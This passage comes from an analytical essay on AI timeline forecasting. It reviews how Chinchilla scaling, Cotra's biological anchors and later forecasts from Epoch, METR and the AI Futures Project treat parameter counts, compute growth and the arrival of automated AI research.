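*How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022), an essay written during a six-hour work trial for Epoch AI, lists eight ways the Chinchilla study might matter.

The most direct argument is that developers had been wasting compute, so they could improve their models at once. Using the original Chinchilla constants, Nardo calculated that a model with 45 billion parameters could match the predicted loss of PaLM, which is 12 times larger, with a quarter of the training compute. With the refitted constants and Nardo's figure for the amount of text PaLM was trained on, a developer could save at most about half the compute. That is still a real gain, but a developer can make it only once.

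The supply of text could also affect parameter counts. Nardo assumed that no more than 3.2 trillion tokens were available. Developers would use them up in May 2025 on the old trend, or in December 2023 if they followed Chinchilla. After that, extra compute could go only into parameters, so Chinchilla's finding, which favoured smaller models, would eventually make models grow faster. The reasoning is sound, but the limit was too low, as Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. One commenter also expected developers to get round the limit by generating their own text and checking it before training on it.

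Nardo was least confident about the argument from algorithms. Under the Chinchilla law, language models are limited by how much data they need, and people can learn from far less. Under the 2020 law, the bottleneck was parameters, and the brain has more of those than any model, so there was no reason to think that anyone could do better. Chinchilla therefore suggests more room for improvement. Nardo compared this to learning that a runner had reached halfway in a good time with her shoelaces untied, which should make you expect a faster finish.

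One commenter objected to the analogy because anyone can tie a shoelace, but nobody knew how to make a network learn from as little data as a person does, and research can be stuck on such problems for decades. Another wrote that finding one large improvement is evidence that more exist, but also leaves one fewer to find. Jacob Cannell drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the analogy. He thought the need for so much data showed that the current recipe would never reach AGI. Whether data inefficiency is good or bad news for progress depends on how soon somebody can fix it, which Chinchilla does not address.

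The essay also makes a mistake about biological anchors. Nardo writes that Cotra sets the parameter count equal to the number of synapses in the brain, then extrapolates the growth of models until they reach it. On this reading, Chinchilla delays the date because parameter counts will grow more slowly. But Cotra derives the count from operations per second, as described above, and only remarks that the result is slightly smaller than the number of synapses. She uses synapses indirectly, to estimate a brain's operations. Her date is the year in which training becomes affordable, and she doesn't use the growth of published models to calculate it. Chinchilla delays that date by raising the amount of data needed for training, as Hilton argues.

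Nardo adds that if a forecaster used the amount of data a brain learns from as the target, Chinchilla would make the predicted date earlier, since models would train on more text. This target isn't promising because GPT-3 had already trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her probability for arrival by 2050 rose from 50% to 60%.

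Her most important reason was a lower bar for what the model had to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the resulting systems could speed up progress and automate the rest of science soon afterwards. One field should be easier to automate than all of them, so the model could be appreciably smaller. A smaller model means a lower P, and dividing P by ten divides the compute by at least 63.

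The lower bar also made long horizons less likely. AI research involves a lot of code, most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, and developers can check quickly whether it works. A model might therefore speed up AI research before it could learn new skills as efficiently as a person. Cotra gave significant weight to a new anchor that scales up language models to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second. This lowers the estimated training compute by another factor of 32 compared with the short-horizon anchor, whose middle value is 32 seconds.

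Other changes were smaller or harder to quantify. Cotra had underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She also thought that useful products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and that AI systems would begin to do some of the research themselves. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten forecasters' expectations.

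Models grew between 2020 and 2022, but Cotra's forecast dates moved mainly because she changed her mind about what a transformative model would have to do.

### Other people's inputs

People who disagree with Cotra can run the model with their own numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest for subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, forecasters answered questions on some of the inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports what happens when their answers replace Cotra's. The forecasters' own timelines for transformative AI were longer than those the model produces from their inputs.

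The forecasters may have been inconsistent, since few people work out what their answers to separate questions jointly imply. They may also have doubted the model. Anyone who thinks a transformative system needs more than a large enough training run, or that such a run will come years after it becomes affordable, should give a later date than the formula does. In either case, the forecasters could have agreed on the price of compute and still disagreed on the date.

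### Which inputs proved wrong

By 2026, a median in the 2050s seemed late to most people who follow the subject. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) reviewed the forecast and concluded that most of it had held up well. Compute did drive progress, and Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were fairly close. The main error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

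Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model with data from Epoch AI. Davidson's version added the effect of AI on AI research and had a median of 2043, but most of Crox's findings apply to Cotra's version too. Cotra and Davidson both expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Developers also ran training for longer, which neither forecaster had modelled. Effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected.

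After five years, the gap between those two rates amounts to a factor of about 230. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of that factor on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet. According to Alexander, later research found that progress looks up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even if she hadn't assumed slower progress, her estimate would have been far too low, because halving every 16 months is a gain of about 70% a year.

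The medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 10¹¹ times the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020. Compute would reach that level in roughly 20 years (2040) if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in just under 11 (early 2031) if it grew 10.7-fold. Crox got a similar answer when he put the new figures into Davidson's version, which then predicted AGI in 2030.

Alexander observes that this matches current opinion, but agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence that the model works, because nobody has yet observed the event it predicts. Crox also saw the data before choosing which inputs to correct.

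The retrospective is less convincing on horizons. Alexander argues that they hardly matter when the gap spans so many orders of magnitude, and that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The median does barely change, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. But a horizon 1,000 times longer would still add about three years at the actual rate of growth and more than five at the rate Cotra expected. A participant in the discussion of *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* estimated that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, is between 1,000 and a million times less efficient than learning to predict text. H was meant to capture roughly this inefficiency, so horizons may matter more as developers use more reinforcement learning.

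Earlier critics had anticipated some of these problems. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than distributions for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. Her model had given less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical median forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the whole approach and expected somebody to find a new method long before the 2050s. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates but that no such method has appeared.

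Cotra's 2022 revision moved her median ten years closer to today's typical dates, largely by lowering the bar for transformative AI and shortening the horizon length. It didn't directly correct the algorithmic trend, her least accurate input, which stayed much the same. Using a faster trend with the original bar would also have moved her dates in that direction.

The assumption that a transformative model needs 300 trillion parameters remains untested. Kimi K3 is about 100 times smaller by total parameters. It uses 104 billion of them for each token, so reading at a human pace takes about 10¹² operations a second, which is Cotra's figure for the brain of a mouse. In 2020 she thought models between a bee and a mouse in ability were consistent with her framework. That comparison is hard to apply to a system that writes software, which may mean she set the required size too high. Algorithmic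 progress could make up for such an error without anyone noticing. A threefold gain every year cuts the compute required by a factor of 59,000 in a decade, and her model doesn't distinguish between savings from fewer parameters, less data or a shorter horizon.

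## What current timeline forecasts use in place of parameter counts

Cotra used the brain to estimate how much compute a transformative model would need. By 2025, forecasters could instead start from trends in what AI systems do. None of the main forecasts of 2025 and 2026 takes a parameter count as an input, though model size still matters for some related questions, such as how many copies of a finished model a developer could run.

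### Task lengths, coding speed and revenue

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes one of the most detailed forecasts. Like Cotra's forecast, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates how much effective compute an advanced system would need, but it does so by extending benchmark trends, which the group considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To forecast when it will arrive, the group began with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon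 of 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The forecasters guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, work out the effective compute that corresponds to it, and estimate when a developer will reach that level of compute.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore added two more trends in August 2026.

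The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI had doubled their speed (an uplift of 2), that the amount of uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

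The starting value is very uncertain, though. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting value of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

The other new trend is revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

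The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turned to a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

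### The speed of research

The November change followed a METR investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a speed-up of 1.7 times.

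A parameter count couldn't have shown this, because it describes a finished model and not how quickly its developer finds improvements. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because the acceleration is clear only if unreleased internal models are included, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) bases its forecast on the growth of compute and the rate of algorithmic progress, with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. METR published it nine months before the AI Futures Project's latest update.

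Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time-horizon trend misleads forecasters. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts. This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as 16 hours of a researcher's ordinary work. It doesn't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic, because Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, and an AI that can't finish long tasks might still speed up the people who use it.

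### Epoch's index and the growth of compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026.

The index lets readers compare how much models improve with size and how much they improve over time. Meta's early open models are useful for this because each family comes in several sizes.

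| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Points per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 7 billion: 96.0 | 65 billion: 109.7 | 14 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 billion: 98.4 | 70 billion: 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 billion: 115.4 | 405 billion: 129.0 | 8 |

Scores at the frontier rise 14 points a year, so a model ten times larger than its sibling is ahead by 7 to 13 months of frontier progress. These figures are rough because each score has a margin of error of several points. They also include the effect of extra training compute, since the larger models used far more of it.

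Parameter count tracks score much less closely across model families than within them. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B came out in the same month of 2023 and score 111.7 and 111.8, though Falcon-180B is about 26 times larger. Gemma 4, released in 2026 with 31 billion parameters, scores 142.4, well above the largest Llama 3.1.

Epoch AI also found that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that leading models were shrinking.

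Forecasters use a separate trend to project future compute. Training compute had been growing about fivefold a year, but a speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expected growth to slow because data centres take a long time to build. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, whose length Epoch AI estimates has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and developers should reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, compute growth would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

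*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out why a slowdown might matter more than it first appears. Its time horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms. A in turn improves according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. The constant β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth of all compute would therefore eventually halve the growth of algorithms too. The number of parameters doesn't appear in either part of the calculation.

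### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and AI researchers. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the panel gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer.

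In the institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median forecast for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. AGI here means AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

A panel has no formula, so its forecasts depend on whatever its members consider important. One expert quoted by Gizmodo thought that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years, and another expected many hidden bottlenecks to appear as AI sped up other parts of the economy. News about model sizes would do little to change either view. But the institute's earlier respondents had a poor record on AI capabilities. In 2022 experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but it did so in 2025.

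### From compute to a plausible size

A forecaster who has only a compute budget can still estimate the size of the model it would train. If developers use 50 tokens per parameter, D = 50N, and the usual formula becomes:

C = 6 × N × 50N = 300N²

With 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, N is about 4.8 trillion active parameters.

The same budget is compatible with very different parameter totals, depending on the ratio of tokens to parameters and on how sparse the model is. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, it would train a model with 7.6 trillion parameters. At 240, a ratio that Nesov considers right for a very sparse mixture of experts, the model would have 2.2 trillion active parameters. If it stored 30 parameters for every one it used, its total would be about 66 trillion.

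The formula is more useful for judging growth rates. When the ratio stays fixed, N grows with the square root of C. If compute grows fivefold a year, models become 2.2 times larger each year, or 100 times larger in a little under six years. The compute trend would therefore produce about the 100-fold increase in the 2019 question if developers kept the ratio fixed. The 10,000-fold condition would require compute to grow more than 20-fold a year.

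### How many copies can run

Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies of the model. The model's size directly affects how many copies they can run, which matters for what happens after AI automates research.

Take a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 10 million seconds, or about four months. The chips must do 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose that running the model takes 1.5 operations per parameter for each token, training takes three times that, and the developer uses 20 tokens per parameter. Add another factor of 1.5 to training for tasks with slower feedback, as in Cotra's horizon length. Then:

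C = 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 20 × N² = 135N²

This gives 471 billion parameters. Each token takes about 7.1 × 10¹¹ operations to produce, so the chips can process 4.24 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second for each task, they can work on about 424,000 tasks at once.

If the model is half as large, the same chips can run about 849,000 tasks. With the same training compute, it would be trained on twice as much text, or 80 tokens per parameter, and its loss would be only about 0.003 higher according to the refitted Chinchilla formula. If loss is a fair guide to how well a model works, a developer who wanted a large AI workforce would have a strong reason to choose the smaller model.

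The number of copies doesn't always rise when models get smaller. A developer who kept to 20 tokens per parameter would need only a quarter of the compute to train the half-size model. If the developer had only enough chips to finish that run in four months, it could run 212,000 tasks, half the original number. Likewise, 100 times more training compute gives a model ten times larger and ten times as many copies, because the chips that train it have 100 times the total computing power. A forecaster has to know whether the hardware is fixed to work out how a change in model size affects the number of copies.

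Forecasts of very fast progress often rely on numbers like these. Cotra and Piper claim in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a lab with AI able to replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. The 424,000 tasks in the example above would be 100,000 times a staff of about four. A run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP would give 42 million tasks, or 100,000 times a staff of about 420.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* defines its milestone for automated research as an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems thinking 30 times as fast. If 10 tokens a second counts as human speed, the original 471-billion-parameter model could do this for a company with about 470 researchers, and the half-size model could do it for twice as many.

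Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that developers can't devote all their training chips to running copies, because they need to train the next model. By the article's guess, a lab spends about 60% of its compute on customers, 30% on training and 10% on experiments. Any AI systems doing research would have to use compute from the experimental share. If the chips in the example are the 30% used for training, that share could support about 141,000 tasks, but this would leave no compute for experiments.

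The article concludes that AI researchers no better than the best people wouldn't be worth running. That seems too strong, since someone still has to write the code for each experiment. But experimental compute also becomes a bottleneck in the AI Futures Project's model, so automating more of the coding helps less and less. The number of AI copies is therefore a poor measure of how much research would speed up.

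### Memory and the size of the largest models

A developer also needs enough fast memory to hold the model. A group of chips with very fast links between them can share the work of reading the model's parameters. In 2023 such a group was usually a server with 8 chips, while newer racks link 72. *Musings on reported cost of compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) lists the memory per group as up to 1.44 terabytes for Nvidia servers, 14 to 20 terabytes for racks, and 49 terabytes for the Google chips that Anthropic was expected to use in 2026. When a model is too large for one group, each token has to pass through several groups in turn, which slows the model down.

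In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov uses this delay to estimate a maximum model size. He targets speeds of up to 80 tokens a second and assumes that the model produces three tokens on each pass, so a pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. On Nvidia's GB200 racks, reading the stored conversation takes 12 milliseconds in all, and reading the parameters takes another 12 for each rack. A pass can therefore go through at most two racks. Half of their combined memory, 14 terabytes, holds about 27 trillion parameters at half a byte each.

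He compares this ceiling with the size that would make good use of the available training compute. The sizes below are total parameters.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Size suited to that compute | Memory ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 trillion | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 10 trillion | 20 to 27 trillion |
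| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,400 trillion | at least 1,700 trillion |

By these estimates, memory held developers back most in 2024, when they had enough compute to train models several times larger than they could serve at a good speed. This complements Erdil's explanation that models shrank because of demand. As the newer racks arrived, developers could use compute they already had, which is a reason to expect faster progress for a few years. From 2028, training compute becomes the limit.

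Ability is likely to grow less than the jump from 10 to 240 trillion parameters between 2026 and 2028 suggests. Training compute grows only 15-fold, and much of the extra size comes from experts that are idle for any given token. A comment under Nesov's post estimates that the 2028 model has about 20 times the effective compute and might improve on the 2026 model by as much as Claude Mythos 5 improved on Sonnet 4.5. The next gain, from 2028 to 2031, would be about two thirds as large and take three years instead of two, so annual progress would be less than half as fast.

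A shortage of text also increases the projected sizes of later models. Nesov assumes that developers have 200 trillion tokens of unique data and partly compensate for running short by using more parameters. His 2031 model is four times larger than it would be with unlimited text. In that case, a higher parameter count would be a sign that developers had no better use for their compute.

All of these numbers depend on guesses about chips, data and sparsity. Developers can also exceed the ceiling by spreading a model over more groups of chips, if they accept slower or more expensive service. Another commenter argued that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, which would make the estimates of model size too high.

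*Slowdown After 2028* gives the more pessimistic case. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029, so that progress equivalent to about six years of recent scaling would take 20 to 25 years. If AI hasn't crossed the crucial thresholds by around 2030, and training models to reason mostly brings out abilities they already had, crossing them could take decades. The slowdown would matter little if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, because AI would have taken over the research before compute slowed, but it matters much more to someone who expects AGI in 2050.

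### Whether size is still worth tracking

Developers of open models publish parameter counts, and anyone who downloads a model can check them. Outsiders can use these counts to work out what a model would cost to serve. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, for example, estimates how much use the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could support if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model. Size also limits how many facts a model can store, and Li's tests suggest that the limit for a given size hasn't changed much over time. Forecasts of cost or factual knowledge should therefore still include parameter counts.

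The case for dropping parameter counts is stronger when forecasting when advanced AI will arrive. The sizes of the leading closed models are uncertain. Developers can also cut the count with better training methods, or raise it by adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model, without a matching change in ability. Benchmark scores and measured research speed do respond to better data, algorithms and training methods, though they have other problems.

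OpenAI has suggested another measure, perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It asked other developers to do the same so that people could judge the pace of progress. Perplexity reflects gains from size, data and algorithms together, but not what a model learns in later training, including much of the reasoning ability behind the gains since 2024. Developers would also have to test on the same text for their figures to be comparable.

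## What forecasters say a jump in model size would do to their dates

The main current forecasts don't use parameter counts, so news of a much larger network could change them only through the forecaster's judgement. A few people have said in advance how such news would change their dates, or what they thought a model of a given size could do.

The two authorities who had told the 2019 poster that model sizes matter a lot presumably meant that larger models would bring advanced AI sooner, but they didn't say how many years sooner. Someone could say that sizes matter a lot whether 10,000-fold growth would move their median date by three years or by thirty. People discussing particular sizes, usually 32 trillion or 100 trillion parameters, gave more useful answers.

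### A hundred trillion parameters by the end of 2024

In 2020, participants in an online forum discussed how likely it was that a later version of GPT would be transformative. One participant took "transformative" to mean AI that permanently raises the growth rate of world GDP three- to tenfold, and was 90% confident that deep learning could produce such AI with enough compute, enough data and the right architecture. This participant expected models with 100 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 and saw a small chance that they would already be transformative. The participant put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2024, 50% by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

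The participant also described how the 50% case might go. In 2024 the first 100-trillion-parameter model writes new mathematical proofs. Its success leads technology companies to spend up to $10 billion each on machines that can train models with quadrillions of parameters. By 2028 to 2030, governments are spending hundreds of billions on supercomputers that draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, and still larger models transform the economy. In this scenario, larger models are more capable, and each success attracts funding for the next model. If the 2024 model had disappointed, companies might not have invested in larger ones.

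The weak point was the amount of compute. The participant first estimated that training a 100-trillion-parameter GPT would take 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips about 100 days. A later comment raised this fourfold, using the rule from Kaplan and colleagues that ten times more compute suits a model about five times larger. But the rule gives a much higher number, since a model 500 times the size of GPT-3 needs about 7,000 times its compute. That is roughly 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have taken those 100,000 chips about eight years. By Nesov's estimates, the largest training runs of 2024 used about a twelfth of that compute.

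No developer has disclosed a model of that size, and Erdil estimates that two of the leading models of 2024 were hundreds of times smaller. But the electricity is arriving sooner than it did in the scenario. By one estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing, spread over several sites, by the end of 2026. A forecaster who had predicted the investment correctly would still have been badly wrong about the parameter counts.

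### Kokotajlo and the 32-trillion-parameter model

Before the Chinchilla study came out, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in which the largest models of 2023 had about half a trillion parameters. A reader pointed out that this was only about four times the size of GPT-3, so the scenario assumed a sharp slowdown in growth. The reader also asked whether a rumour that GPT-4 might have 32 trillion parameters would change the prediction.

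Kokotajlo replied that he expected growth in dense models to slow significantly. A dense model with 32 trillion parameters by 2023 would surprise him and shorten his timelines, unless it performed worse than the scaling trends predicted. He thought a model that matched the trends would be almost human-level at predicting text and answering multiple-choice questions, and much more useful after further training. When pressed for a new median, he suggested 2027 or so, without much confidence.

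This is close to an ideal answer to the 2019 question because it gives a model size and type, a deadline and a new date. But Kokotajlo didn't say in the exchange what his median was before the update, so the answer doesn't show how far it moved.

The answer also depends on more than size. Under the 2020 scaling law, a 32-trillion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly 19 times Nesov's estimate for the largest training runs of 2023. Anyone who learned that such a model existed would also learn that some developer had far more money and chips than expected. That would be a good reason to forecast earlier dates even if the parameter count stayed secret. The answer depends on performance too, since it makes an exception for an underwhelming model.

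Nobody built the larger model, and Kokotajlo was right about the slowdown in model growth, since PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was still the largest dense model of published size in 2023. His dates are near 2027 anyway. In the AI Futures Project's latest update, he expects a Superhuman AI Researcher that year, though this may not be the milestone he had in mind earlier. He now bases his forecast on coding uplift and the speed of research.

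The reader would also expect advanced AI within four or five years if dense models kept growing and their performance stayed on trend. GPT-3 had frightened the reader because further growth seemed likely to follow very soon. When it didn't, the reader became less worried, probably by too much. Growth did slow, and the record parameter count for dense models only about tripled between GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in 2022, but during that time researchers found out how to get better results from smaller models.

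### The rumour about GPT-4

In August 2021 a larger number replaced 32 trillion when Cerebras, a company that makes unusually large AI chips, announced that a cluster of 192 of its machines could support a model with 120 trillion parameters. In VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021), Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said this would increase the size of the largest networks a hundredfold. The company had tested the cluster with synthetic parameters but hadn't trained a model of that size.

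In WIRED's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Feldman also said that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. He added that it wouldn't be ready for several years.

The claim was second-hand and came from someone selling hardware for models of that size, but people who followed the field didn't find it absurd. One participant in another forum discussion based a forecast on model sizes having grown about a hundredfold in each of the previous two years. Others mentioned that Microsoft was aiming for 100 trillion parameters with its ZeRO training software, and that Nvidia had claimed it could handle such models by 2023. The person who remembered Nvidia's claim suspected it was over-optimistic marketing and might be off by a couple of years.

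One forum user sent Feldman's remark to a commenter to encourage them to finish a promised essay on the future of computer hardware, which later appeared. Another got the impression from the remark that GPT-4 would be gigantic, until someone pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had explicitly contradicted the figure in a later Q&A. Neither user reported changing a forecast date because of the rumour.

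The rumour persisted despite the denial. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, press reports put it at about a trillion parameters. In *GPT-4 specs 1 trillion parameters*, a forum discussion of that figure, one participant said that most people there had expected about six times the size of GPT-3, and that this was a hundredth of the size promised in newsletters and Twitter memes. People now usually quote 1.8 trillion, which is 56 times smaller than the rumoured figure.

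Another participant had estimated GPT-4's size at 400 billion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to a trillion, by applying scaling laws to Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. Someone who reasons this way has already taken the compute into account, so a leaked parameter count is mainly a check on the calculation and gives little reason to change a timeline.

### Barak's estimate for 10 to 100 trillion parameters

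A year after Feldman's remark, the computer scientist Boaz Barak estimated what models of this size might do and cost in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022). He first distinguished several meanings of AGI. He dismissed passing IQ tests as more of a parlour trick, and thought conscious or malicious superintelligence too speculative for calculation. He chose an intermediate target, a system that works as well as an above-average employee in many jobs that can be done remotely. For the sake of argument, he assumed that scale alone could produce it.

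Barak's main evidence was BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks scored so that 0 is about as good as guessing and 100 is near-perfect. On many tasks the best models scored below 20. On one group of tasks, a simple extrapolation gave about 4 more points for every tenfold increase in size, so models would have to grow tenfold 15 times to get from 20 to 80. But PaLM had improved faster than the trend, and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein guessed that 1 to 10 trillion parameters would be enough for expert performance on 80% of the tasks. Barak concluded that 10 to 100 trillion parameters might well reach his target or come close, but stressed that this estimate was extremely rough.

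He expected gradual progress because scores often rise with the logarithm of size. If developers built a virtual sixth-grader, he thought the next year would bring a virtual seventh-grader, not an Einstein. On this view, a 100-fold increase in size would raise scores only twice as much as a tenfold increase.

Cost was a bigger obstacle. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to the parameters, training cost grows with the square of the parameter count. Starting from $5 million for GPT-3, which he rounded to 100 billion parameters, Barak calculated a cost of $50 billion for a model with 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for one with 100 trillion. No one could have afforded GPT-4 as Feldman described it, at least if OpenAI had trained it on enough text to make the size worthwhile.

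Barak then estimated that running a model with X trillion parameters would cost, optimistically, $X per 10,000 tokens, which is about as many as a person speaks in an hour. But the model would also need tokens to reason before answering, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. This raised the total to between 100,000 and a million tokens an hour, and the cost to between $10X and $100X. An hour of work from a 10-trillion-parameter model would therefore cost $100 to $1,000. Barak called this tight, and thought ten times more would be too much.

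If the unverified figure of 10 trillion parameters is right, Claude Mythos has reached the low end of Barak's range, though as a mixture of experts rather than the dense model he had in mind. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5. If output tokens cost five times as much, Barak's 100,000 to a million tokens an hour would cost $5 to $50, about a twentieth of his estimate. Better chips and the use of only some of the parameters for each token each account for some of the difference.

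It is harder to judge whether such a model can replace an above-average remote worker. Barak worried about reliability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. METR's time horizons suggest that models have become much better at long tasks, but part of that improvement came while the leading models were shrinking, so size can't be the whole explanation.

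### Reactions to the large models of 2026

After the size of Claude Mythos was reported, one commenter in a discussion of Nesov's projections concluded that model size was "back to being important". The commenter had read that OpenAI was preparing a 10-trillion-parameter model in response to Mythos. The parameter counts were hearsay, so the commenter seems to have changed their mind because scaling had produced a better model. They then worried about which companies had chips with enough memory to compete, but didn't mention when AGI would arrive.

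Another comment in that discussion estimates that Nesov's 2028 model would have about 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 one. The commenter started with the 15-fold growth in training compute rather than the 24-fold growth in parameters, doubled it to allow for the benefit of adding more experts, and then reduced the result because the later model would be short of text.

### Why a jump might mean little

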